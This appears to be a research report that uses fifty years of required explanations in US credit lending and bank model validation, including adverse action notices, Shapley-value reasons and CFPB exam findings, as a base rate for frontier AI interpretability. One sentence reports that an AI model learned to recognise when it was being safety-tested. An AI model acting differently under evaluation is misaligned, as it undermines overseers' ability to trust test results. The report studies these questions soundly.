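# How often required explanations of algorithms have changed decisions: the record in credit, banking and medicine as a base rate for frontier AI interpretability

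## What it means for an explanation to change a decision

An *explanation requirement* is a rule or official expectation that the maker or user of a model give reasons for its outputs or show how it works. A *model* here is any formula or program that turns facts about a case into a score, forecast or decision. The oldest large example is in American consumer lending, where lenders must tell applicants why they were turned down. That duty is about fifty years old. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024) cites a Senate report from the 94th Congress (1975 to 1977) in a circular on it. Banks, makers of medical devices and public bodies have since also had to explain or document their models.

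The usual argument for requiring explanations of algorithms is that they expose faults, which somebody then fixes. We can check the record for how often a lender, hospital or agency changed the model it was using once it had the explanation. AI companies now hope to learn whether their most capable models are safe to release by studying those models' internal workings. Decades of required explanations of simpler models offer a first estimate of how often such knowledge changes what an organisation puts into use.

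### Who receives the explanation

A US lender must give anyone it refuses or treats less favourably an *adverse action notice*, which states the specific reasons for the decision. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on the rule, says these reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that refuses a car loan can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's period of residence was too short.

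Inside a bank, the reader of an explanation is a validator. *Model validation* is a critical check of a model's design, results and limits. Banks usually do it before a model is first used and repeat it later. A validator might open the developers' file on a new car-loan model and ask why it includes length of residence. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced the guidance they had used since 2011 with a Federal Reserve letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to that letter, calls this kind of critical review *effective challenge* when the reviewers have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

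A bank examiner, who inspects banks for a regulator, may ask for the same file and for evidence that someone at the bank challenged it. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models. Regulators rescinded that guidance in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

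A judge sees the explanation only if somebody sues. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), which the CFPB cites in its circular, an applicant refused credit by General Motors' lending arm took the company to a federal appeals court over the reasons given in its notice. A lender that loses such a case can rewrite its letters and keep using the same model.

### One loan model, checked in different ways

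Suppose the car lender uses a scorecard. An applicant gets 10 points for each full year at her present address, up to 50 points, and 60 points if she uses less than half of her credit-card limit. She loses 30 points for each payment she missed in the past two years. The lender approves anyone with 70 points or more. An applicant who moved in a year ago, uses less than half of her limit and missed one payment has 10 + 60 − 30 = 40 points, so the lender refuses her.

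The scorecard is a *transparent model*, meaning that anyone who has it can read the full rule. A reader can work out that with five years at one address, this applicant would have scored 80 points and received a loan. The reader can also see that an applicant can lose 40 points for a recent move but loses 30 for a missed payment. Recent movers may really be that risky, but the reader can see the exact penalty and argue about whether it is justified.

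Suppose the lender now replaces the scorecard with a program that averages several hundred decision trees. The whole rule is too complex for anyone to take in, so the lender runs a separate method on the finished program. For the same applicant, the method returns −25 for length of residence, −18 for the missed payment and +12 for card use. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. It is also a *feature attribution*, the most popular kind in practice, because it assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the output.

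The numbers look like the scorecard's points, but the points are the model itself, whereas the attribution is a second calculation about the model and can be wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which. Even when an explanation matches the model's predictions, it can misdescribe how the model reaches them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions quite accurately, even though the model never uses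 race. In the car-loan case, the equivalent mistake would be to tell the applicant that she lost points for renting, when the program has no field for renting and only penalises recent moves.

Rudin's remedy is to use transparent models for high-stakes decisions. It rests on her claim that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data come in a table with meaningful columns, as credit files do. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages for photographs. A milder reply to her objection is that a rough attribution may still be useful if the reader treats it as something to test. For example, a validator who sees −25 for length of residence can change that one input and see how the score changes.

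*Outcome testing* compares a model's outputs with what happened afterwards, or across groups, without looking inside the model. Say the tree program gave 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, and 50 of them defaulted, so the forecast was right on average. The analyst then separates out the 200 borrowers who had recently moved and finds only 4 defaults among them, or 2%, against 46 among the other 800. The program overstates the risk of lending to movers, but the test doesn't show which part of the program is responsible, and the analyst had to wait for the loans to run. She also can't tell whether the applicants the lender refused would have defaulted, since they had no loan to repay.

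### The six steps

Legal scholars have long doubted that forcing one party to inform another does much good. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) surveyed the evidence on loan terms, medical consent and contract small print, and concluded that such rules chronically fail because success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and recipients. A reviewer of their later book, writing in The Regulatory Review, thought that they overreached and ignored many situations in which mandatory disclosure does seem to work. Their criticism was also limited to the standard packet of facts that a layperson gets before an unfamiliar choice. The notice to a refused borrower is similar to that packet, but a validator who can require more analysis from the developers is in a much better position.

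Still, the idea of a series applies to both. For an explanation to lead to the repair of a fault in a model, six things have to happen.

1. *Somebody produces the explanation.* This can fail at the outset. The Federal Reserve warns that a bank which buys a model from a vendor may not receive the code, data or method behind it.
2. *The explanation is true to the model.* Rudin's objection belongs here. So does a weakness that Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists among the limits of current methods: small changes in the input can produce drastically different explanations.
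3. *Somebody reads it.* For Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, the finding that stood out from interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations was who the readers were. They were mostly the engineers who had built the model, and seldom the people whom it affected.
4. *The reader recognises a fault.* "Length of residence" on a notice gives the applicant no means of knowing whether the lender weighed it sensibly. Researchers have rarely tested whether explanations make sense to people at all. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found human studies in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They searched by keyword, so they may have missed some, though hardly enough to alter the picture.
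5. *The reader has the power to act.* An applicant can complain or go to another lender. She cannot edit the scorecard. The definition of effective challenge includes standing for this reason.
6. *The model changes.* A manager with full authority may agree that there is a fault and keep the model anyway, because it makes money or because a replacement would take a year.

Let *p*₁ be the probability of the first step, and let each later *p* be the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability that the explanation leads to a repair is then the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆. With an invented value of 0.8 for every step, the product is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. At 0.9 it is about 0.53, and at 0.5 it is below 0.02. One weak step can make a repair unlikely even when the others are strong, since five steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1 give less than 0.08. Better explanation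 methods alone therefore have a limited effect. If every step starts at 0.8, a method that was always faithful to the model would raise that step to 1 and the product from 0.26 to 0.33.

The calculation assumes that there is a fault to find. If only one model in five has a serious fault, explanations will lead to repairs in about 5% of all models, and most of the rest will go unrepaired because nothing was wrong with them. A model may also have many readers, which can raise the chance of a repair. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.26 chance of success, would catch the fault about 95% of the time. But real attempts are seldom independent. Ten validators who rely on the same misleading attribution will all be misled, and ten thousand applicants who receive the same uninformative notice are no better placed to find the fault than one applicant.

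### How large the effect was, and what caused it

"The explanation had an effect" can mean that a lender reworded a letter or that a hospital switched off a program. This report uses a scale of four grades to distinguish such cases.

| Grade | Effect | In the car-loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No documented effect | The lender sends its notices and keeps the scorecard |
| 1 | Paperwork or process changed | The lender rewrites its notices or adds a sign-off; the scores stay as they were |
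| 2 | Model edited or its use restricted | The lender cuts the points for residence, or stops scoring people who have just moved |
| 3 | Model rejected or withdrawn | The lender scraps the scorecard |

A *decision change* is a documented edit, restriction, delay, rejection or withdrawal of a model, so it corresponds to grades 2 and 3. A delay counts as grade 2 because nobody may use the model during that time.

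Grade 0 means that no effect is documented publicly, though there may have been one. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers mainly used explanations to check models before deployment, and when an engineer drops a bad input at that stage, the public seldom learns of it. Rudin describes such a case from her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but reading the results allowed her team to correct errors in the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. Bank validation reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't see any effects they record.

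A requirement to explain decisions can also have an effect before any explanation exists. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, observes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity keeps AI models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. A lender that never builds an opaque model because of such a rule has no explanation to read or withdrawal to report, but the rule has still had an effect without revealing a fault.

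The grades measure the size of a change, but not its cause. Identifying the cause requires a *counterfactual test* of whether other evidence would have led to the same change anyway. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to define an action as a decision that people take in response to an insight into a model and that "would not have been taken otherwise".

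In the tree program example, a validator reads the attributions in March and objects to the weight on length of residence. In April an analyst reports that movers default at 2% against a forecast of 5%, and in May the lender removes the input. This is plainly grade 2, and the attribution came first, but the outcome test might have been enough to prompt the change. Minutes from March recording a decision to remove the input would show that the explanation caused it. If the March minutes show that managers dismissed the objection, and the May minutes cite only the default figures, the credit belongs to outcome testing. Often there are no minutes. Explanations deserve partial credit where the outcome test revealed that something was wrong and the explanation showed what to fix, or where the explanation brought forward by a year a change that was coming anyway. Any count of these cases involves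 judgement.

### From past cases to a first estimate

A *base rate* is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The set is called the *reference class*, and it is hard to choose. If a bank's validators reviewed forty models and changed ten, the starting estimate for the next review is 25%. But if twelve of the forty were machine-learned models and six of those changed, and the next model is also machine-learned, 50% looks like the better guess, though it rests on fewer cases. If the cases were instead the notices the bank had sent to refused applicants, the rate would be near zero. All three rates could be correct, because they reflect different choices about what counts as an explanation and who was in a position to use it. Calculating rates from the actual record requires the same choice, with much poorer data.

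Frontier *interpretability*, the new case, is research that tries to understand the most capable general-purpose AI models from their internal workings rather than from their behaviour alone. The hope is for what Amodei calls an "MRI for AI" that could diagnose the models' faults. Researchers dispute its practical effect. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to narrower practical tasks. Yet the team also credits the field's methods with keeping a pre-release safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 useful after the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested.

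## Reasons given to people refused credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from turning women down because of their sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the law to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and gave refused applicants the right to know why. A lender that has to explain a refusal in writing may find it harder to refuse someone for a reason it couldn't admit to. The applicant learns what to improve, or discovers that the lender relied on a mistake in her file.

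### What a lender must tell the applicant

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which applies to almost every creditor and to business loans as well as consumer ones. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules, and Congress transferred them to the CFPB in July 2011, as the bureau explained when it republished them in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, it can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that it followed internal policy. The CFPB's official commentary also bars the lender from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the car was a principal reason for a low score on a car loan application, the lender must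 list "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repayment. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that relied on outside information, usually a credit report, must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate in it. Since 2011 the lender must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries, according to a rule notice from the Federal Reserve Board (2011). Listing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain a score that a credit bureau supplied, while ECOA requires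 the lender to explain its own decision to refuse. A lender that refuses someone over unpaid debts must name the unpaid debts rather than just say that it consulted a report.

### Choosing the reasons on a scorecard

Few applicants score full marks on any factor, so a lender has to decide which lost points count as reasons for refusal. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 100 and three factors: card utilisation (the share of her card limits that the applicant is using), recent enquiries (other lenders' requests to see her file) and account age (how long she has held her accounts).

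| | Card utilisation | Recent enquiries | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points | 60 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Average applicant | 45 | 38 | 26 | 109 |
| This applicant | 20 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Shortfall from the maximum | 40 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Shortfall from the average | 25 | 8 | 1 | 34 |

Card utilisation is the main reason on either calculation. If the lender gives two reasons, the second is account age when the lender measures lost points from the maximum, and recent enquiries when it measures them from the average. The applicant lost half the available points for account age, but so did nearly everyone else. The choice affects what she does next, because she can stop applying for cards this month but can only wait for her accounts to get older.

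The CFPB's commentary names two acceptable methods for choosing which reasons to give. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, either the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The commentary doesn't list distance from the maximum, but the bureau also accepts any method with "substantially similar" results. A lender that measures from the maximum would have to show that its method usually produces the same reasons, and for this applicant it produces different reasons from the all-applicant method.

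The two approved methods can also rank the reasons differently. If people who just passed averaged 32 points for enquiries and 30 for account age, this applicant's shortfalls would be 2 and 5, and account age would again rank second. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore send her different reasons while both following the commentary.

### Choosing the reasons on a machine-learning model

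On a scorecard, each factor has its own points. In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of one input can depend on the values of several others, so no factor has a fixed number of points to subtract. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022) proposes a feature attribution method for finding the reasons for a refusal in such models. The lender picks a reference record, for example that of an approved applicant. It then switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the refused applicant's and notes how much the score changes at each switch. Because these changes depend on the order of switching, the lender averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

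Let *x* be the applicant's record, *r* the reference record and *f* the model's score, arranged so that a higher score means more risk. For any set *S* of factors, let *v*(*S*) be the rise in the score when the factors in *S* take the applicant's values and all the others keep the reference's. If there are *J* factors, the contribution of factor *j* is its Shapley value:

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*J* − |*S*| − 1)! / *J*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

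The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* switch before *j*. With three factors, this share is 1/3 when *j* switches first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other factor switches before it, and 1/3 when *j* switches last. The second bracket is the change in the score when *j* switches after the factors in *S*. The contributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), the gap between the two scores, and the lender prints the factors with the largest contributions.

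When factors interact, the averaging can hide the one that matters most to the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5 whatever else is in the file. If credit history switches before utilisation, it contributes 0 and utilisation contributes 4. If utilisation switches first, it contributes 0 and credit history contributes 4. Averaging the two orders gives each of these factors 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting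 either factor on the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in other cases. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for the applicant. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

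The reference record matters as much as the formula. On a scorecard, the order in which factors are switched between the reference's values and the applicant's doesn't affect the result, so a factor's Shapley value is the difference in points between the two on that factor. The values are the shortfalls of 40, 10 and 25 if the reference has full marks on everything, but 25, 8 and 1 if it is the average applicant. A lender that adopts Shapley values therefore still has to choose a reference, and here that choice changes which factor is given as the second reason.

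Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show that the main reason can also change with the comparison group, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. They trained a tree model on simulated credit files, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue debt, and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as card limits. Delinquency was the main reason when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. The main reason became her use of revolving credit when she was compared with people whose payment histories were more like hers, who used 27% of their limits on average.

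Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because a notice explains why somebody was refused rather than approved. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, but their example uses a much stronger reference, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The argument for a near-passing reference seems right to me, but it doesn't settle which near-passing applicants to use, and that choice changed the main reason in the simulation.

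Exact calculation also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. For J factors, a lender needs one run of the model for every combination, or 2ᴶ runs per reference. Sudjianto and Burakov sorted their inputs into six groups, which took 64 runs for each reference and 3,200 for each applicant. A model with a thousand inputs has more combinations than any computer could run, so the lender must group the inputs or settle for an approximation. But if the lender groups them and "revolving credit" contributes most to the refusal, the lender still doesn't know whether to state the reason as a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

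Even a correctly calculated reason doesn't show whether the model is right to hold that factor against the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this separately. Suppose that people with the same payment history, enquiries and other factors default 10% of the time, and that adding an applicant's use of revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%. Her odds of defaulting rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, which makes them 2.25 times as high, so this factor helps predict default. In other cases it may add little to what the payment history already shows, even though the model gives it a large share of the score gap. The lender could then send a truthful notice about a badly weighted factor, and finding the error would require data on who defaulted.

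In 2023, the research organisation FinRegLab and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested commercial and open-source tools for explaining credit models. Some tools reliably identified the inputs that influenced a model's predictions, even when the model was complex, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. Because the experiment tested only the tools, it shows that a lender can obtain a usable explanation, but not that any lender changed a model after reading one.

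### What examiners found at car and card lenders

CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports findings from the bureau's inspections of lenders that used complex scoring models. To keep the lenders anonymous, it always refers to "institutions" in the plural, even when a finding concerns only one, so outsiders cannot work out what share of lenders had a problem.

Some of the car lenders used models with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that these lenders had not validated their process for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices, so they had been sending out reasons without establishing that they were accurate. Examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the bureau published.

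This is grade 1 on the effect scale, since the lenders changed their procedures but the bureau reports no change to a model. The examiners found fault with the explanations themselves, so the explanations can hardly be credited with exposing the problem. The bureau doesn't say how many notices gave wrong reasons, whether the lenders' own tests later found any, or what would count as passing those tests. A passing standard is hard to set, because Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests of an explanation's accuracy can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while another deletes those inputs and checks whether the prediction changes.

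Examiners also asked the car lenders how they had chosen their inputs. The lenders had no adequate process for checking beforehand whether an input might act as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. They kept any input that appeared to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, and had no clear business justification for some of the inputs they had identified as most predictive of protected characteristics. Here examiners did learn something from how the lenders had built their models, although the lenders had identified the suspect inputs through their own statistical analysis. The examiners ordered a review of the inputs and models. The lenders proposed new policies in response, which is again grade 1.

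Examiners at the card lenders first compared approvals and prices across groups and found that Black and Hispanic applicants did disproportionately worse than white applicants. They traced part of the gap to certain scoring models. They then used open-source software to search for versions of those models with smaller disparities, keeping the same type of algorithm and the same credit strategy. For most of the models reviewed, they found a potential alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predicted about as well as the original.

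Reading notices would have been a poor way to find this disparity, because a notice compares one person with a reference, and a disparity only appears across thousands of decisions. Every refused Black applicant could receive an accurate letter about card utilisation while the model as a whole disadvantaged Black applicants more than it needed to. The examiners needed access to the models and the data, but the bureau describes no step at which they relied on an explanation of an individual decision.

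They directed the card lenders to document the business need for each model that produced disparities, to search for less discriminatory versions, and to adopt them where appropriate. By publication the lenders had begun to develop processes for the search. This is also grade 1, and it resulted from outcome testing. It would become grade 2 or 3 if a lender edited or replaced a model as a result, but the bureau doesn't report that any had done so.

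### What happens after the letter arrives

A refused applicant can use the notice to get a copy of her credit report and dispute any errors in it. In a Federal Trade Commission study reported to Congress in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three national credit bureaus. About 26% found at least one error that might matter to their score, and 21% had a report changed after disputing it. The score changed for 13%, and for about 5% it improved enough to put them in a lower-risk group, which could mean a cheaper loan.

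These people were a sample of the public, and most had not just been refused a loan. They also had help that people who receive an ordinary notice don't get. The study therefore shows that there are errors for notices to uncover, but not how many notices do so. A successful dispute can greatly benefit the person who makes it, but it is grade 0 on the effect scale because the credit bureau corrects one record and the lender's model doesn't change. A lender might notice that disputes kept involving the same unreliable input and drop it, which would be grade 2, but lenders don't publish such changes.

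Applicants can also complain in public. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences, and customer service staff could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. In March 2021, after analysing data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances could still have quite different credit histories.

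The department did criticise the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. By then Apple had started a programme that told some rejected applicants how they could qualify. Changes of that sort are grade 1. The investigation began because customers compared their results with each other, and an analysis of results across all the applicants settled the question of discrimination. Better explanations at the start might have prevented much of the anger, but the department found no discriminatory model for them to expose.

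### The models that lenders never build

The best argument for the duty is that a lender that knows it will have to print its reasons may choose a different model in the first place, whether or not anyone reads the letters. If it can't leave out a principal reason, it has some incentive to avoid inputs it would be embarrassed to print or unable to defend in court. It also has an incentive to use models that make the reasons easy to calculate. Nair and colleagues point out that the calculations are simple when a model's inputs act alone or in small combinations, and they give explicit formulas for interactions between two and three inputs. A lender could meet its legal duty more easily by limiting its model to such interactions. Amodei makes a stronger version of the same point when he observes that the law keeps opaque AI out of mortgage decisions.

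If this is right, fifty years of notices could have improved lending models considerably while barely registering on the effect scale. The size of the effect is hard to determine because banks had other reasons to prefer scorecards, which are cheap, familiar and easy to check, and bank supervisors were asking for documentation of models anyway. It would help to compare lending models with models that the same lenders use where they owe no notice, such as those used to choose who is sent advertising. If those models were much more complex than the lending models, with similar data and similar sums at stake, the duty to give notice would be a plausible cause of the difference.

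The car lenders are evidence against a strong effect. They had to give reasons the whole time and still built models with more than a thousand inputs. They could do this partly because reasons can be produced after a model is built. Nair and colleagues' method works with any type of model, so a lender can build whatever predicts best and attach a program that produces the reasons. As such programs become easier to buy, the duty has less influence on which model a lender chooses, unless regulators insist on proof that the reasons are accurate.

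### What the law requires now

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that used a post-hoc method to explain its decisions had to be able to validate that method. On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

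The duty comes from the statute, so it survived. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored. An examiner could still argue that a lender with an untested method has no way of meeting that standard, but she could no longer cite the circular in support.

A larger change, to the rules on discrimination, followed in 2026. Since 1977 Regulation B had recognised an *effects test*, also called disparate impact. Under this test, a lending practice that disadvantaged one group more than others could be unlawful even if nobody intended that, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't meet as well in a less unequal way. The test was the legal basis for telling card lenders to look for less discriminatory models. The bureau removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, and Regulation B now states that the test does not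 apply under ECOA. The rule left the section on adverse action notices unchanged, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

The bureau's argument is based on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted effects-based claims under the housing and age discrimination laws, but those laws also contain phrases about practices that otherwise make housing unavailable or adversely affect someone's employment. ECOA has no such phrase, and the bureau takes this to mean that it covers only intentional discrimination. NCLC replies that Congress modelled ECOA on employment cases in which the Supreme Court had already accepted effects-based claims, and that regulators and courts had read ECOA as allowing them for fifty years.

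Lenders still have reasons to test for unequal results. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's guide for lenders, lists the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the laws of states such as California, New York and Massachusetts. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to reject the bureau's reading. But for car loans and credit cards, the federal rules now require lenders to give reasons and give examiners no ground to object to unequal results alone. In the January 2025 findings, examiners identified specific models with better alternatives by comparing results.

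Examiners may therefore pay more attention to inputs. The new rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. To prove that, an examiner would need evidence of why the lender chose the input, and Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) says this would likely be emails and other documents. An odd reason on a notice could prompt someone to ask for those documents, but the notice wouldn't show the lender's intent.

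Two groups of plaintiffs have challenged the rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington on 27 May 2026, together with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms that help lenders test their models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it is in force, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A win for either group could restore the effects test, but neither case seeks to change the duty to give reasons.

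## Model validation in banks

A bank's validator, unlike an applicant refused credit, can ask the developers for code, data and further tests, and can withhold approval from a new model. If explanations regularly lead organisations to change their models, they should do so in bank model validation.

For fifteen years US banks organised this work around SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The letter was not a regulation, but Orrick describes substantial spending by banks on regular revalidation, documentation and model risk departments. Orrick also describes complaints that the letter had turned into stricter rules than the agencies intended, especially for small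 banks.

### One credit model from inventory to approval

Suppose the car lender is a bank, and its developers want to replace the scorecard with the program that averages several hundred decision trees. They first enter the program in the *model inventory*, the bank's list of its models. The entry records what the program is for, who is responsible for it and when validators last reviewed it. They can fill this in without knowing how the program reaches its forecasts. The inventory can still reveal a problem, such as a branch setting interest rates with a model that validators approved only for accepting or refusing loans.

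Validators then assess *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. This step depends on explanations more than any other. Validators read the developers' reasons for choosing each input, and for a tree program they would probably also run a post-hoc method. One common method is a *partial dependence plot*. The validator takes a sample of applicants, sets missed payments to zero for all of them, leaves the rest of each record unchanged and averages the program's forecasts. She repeats this with one, two and three missed payments. Suppose the average forecast risk of default is 3%, 5%, 9% and 6%.

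Suppose a validator notices that a lending program rates borrowers with three missed payments as safer than borrowers with two. When the validator asks why, the developers discover that loan officers used to refuse almost everyone with three missed payments, except those who brought a guarantor. The data don't record guarantors, so the program has learned that people with three missed payments are fairly safe. That is true of the borrowers in the data, who had guarantors, but the program would now start to approve applicants without one, who are much riskier.

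Comparing forecasts with outcomes on past loans wouldn't expose this fault, because the same officers chose those borrowers too. The explanation therefore has an advantage over outcome testing here. But a table of past default rates by number of missed payments would show the same dip, so a careful analyst might have found it without an explanation tool. The tool is more valuable when the odd pattern involves several inputs and nobody would think to make the right table.

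Validators also check the code. Suppose the developers trained the model on monthly income, but the bank's live system sends it annual income. The model would then treat every applicant's income as twelve times what it is. Feature attributions that the developers calculated on their own data would still look sensible. A validator can catch the mistake without an explanation of either system by running the same applicants through the developers' system and the live one and comparing the scores.

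In *outcomes analysis* the validator works from results alone. Her main tool is *back-testing*, which compares past forecasts with what happened. Suppose the program gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so it predicted 80 defaults, and there were 110. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation of the count is √(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 9, so an excess of 30 is very unlikely to be chance. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the validator has to consider whether the year was unusual before she blames the program. She may also run the old scorecard on the same borrowers to see whether the new program does better, or check whether officers were usually right when they overruled the program. If they were, they are noticing something that the program misses.

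Once the program is in use, the bank monitors it. Many lenders calculate a *population stability index*, which measures how far the applicants have changed since the developers built the model. Suppose 20% of applicants originally fell in the lowest band of scores, 50% in the middle and 30% at the top, and the shares are now 35%, 45% and 20%. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results:

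0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) − 0.05 × ln(0.45/0.50) − 0.10 × ln(0.20/0.30) ≈ 0.13

A common rule of thumb is that an index value above 0.1 deserves a look and one above 0.25 deserves a thorough review. The index doesn't show why scores have fallen or whether the forecasts have got worse. An analyst might then use feature attributions to see which inputs are responsible.

Validators can approve a model, approve it with conditions or reject it. SR 11-7 advised banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to restrict its use tightly, until the deficiencies were fixed, and to reject the model if they were too severe to fix. These outcomes are grades 2 and 3 on the effect scale, so the 2011 guidance gave validators a direct way to get a faulty model changed. Whether they could do so in practice depended on what the letter called "incentives, competence, and influence", as Orrick notes. For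 example, a validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has an incentive to approve it, however well she understands it.

### How widely banks use explanation tools

*Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey of about 120 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI applied some explanation method. Feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence on a model, was the most popular at 72%, and 64% used Shapley values. Banks that answered a European Banking Authority consultation named Shapley values most often, according to the authority's 2023 report on machine learning in the models banks use to calculate their capital.

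Yet 46% of the British firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because they had bought models from other companies, while 34% said they understood it completely. A bank can run an attribution method on a purchased model if it can send in inputs and read the outputs, but a validator can't use the result to answer questions about the vendor's data and design.

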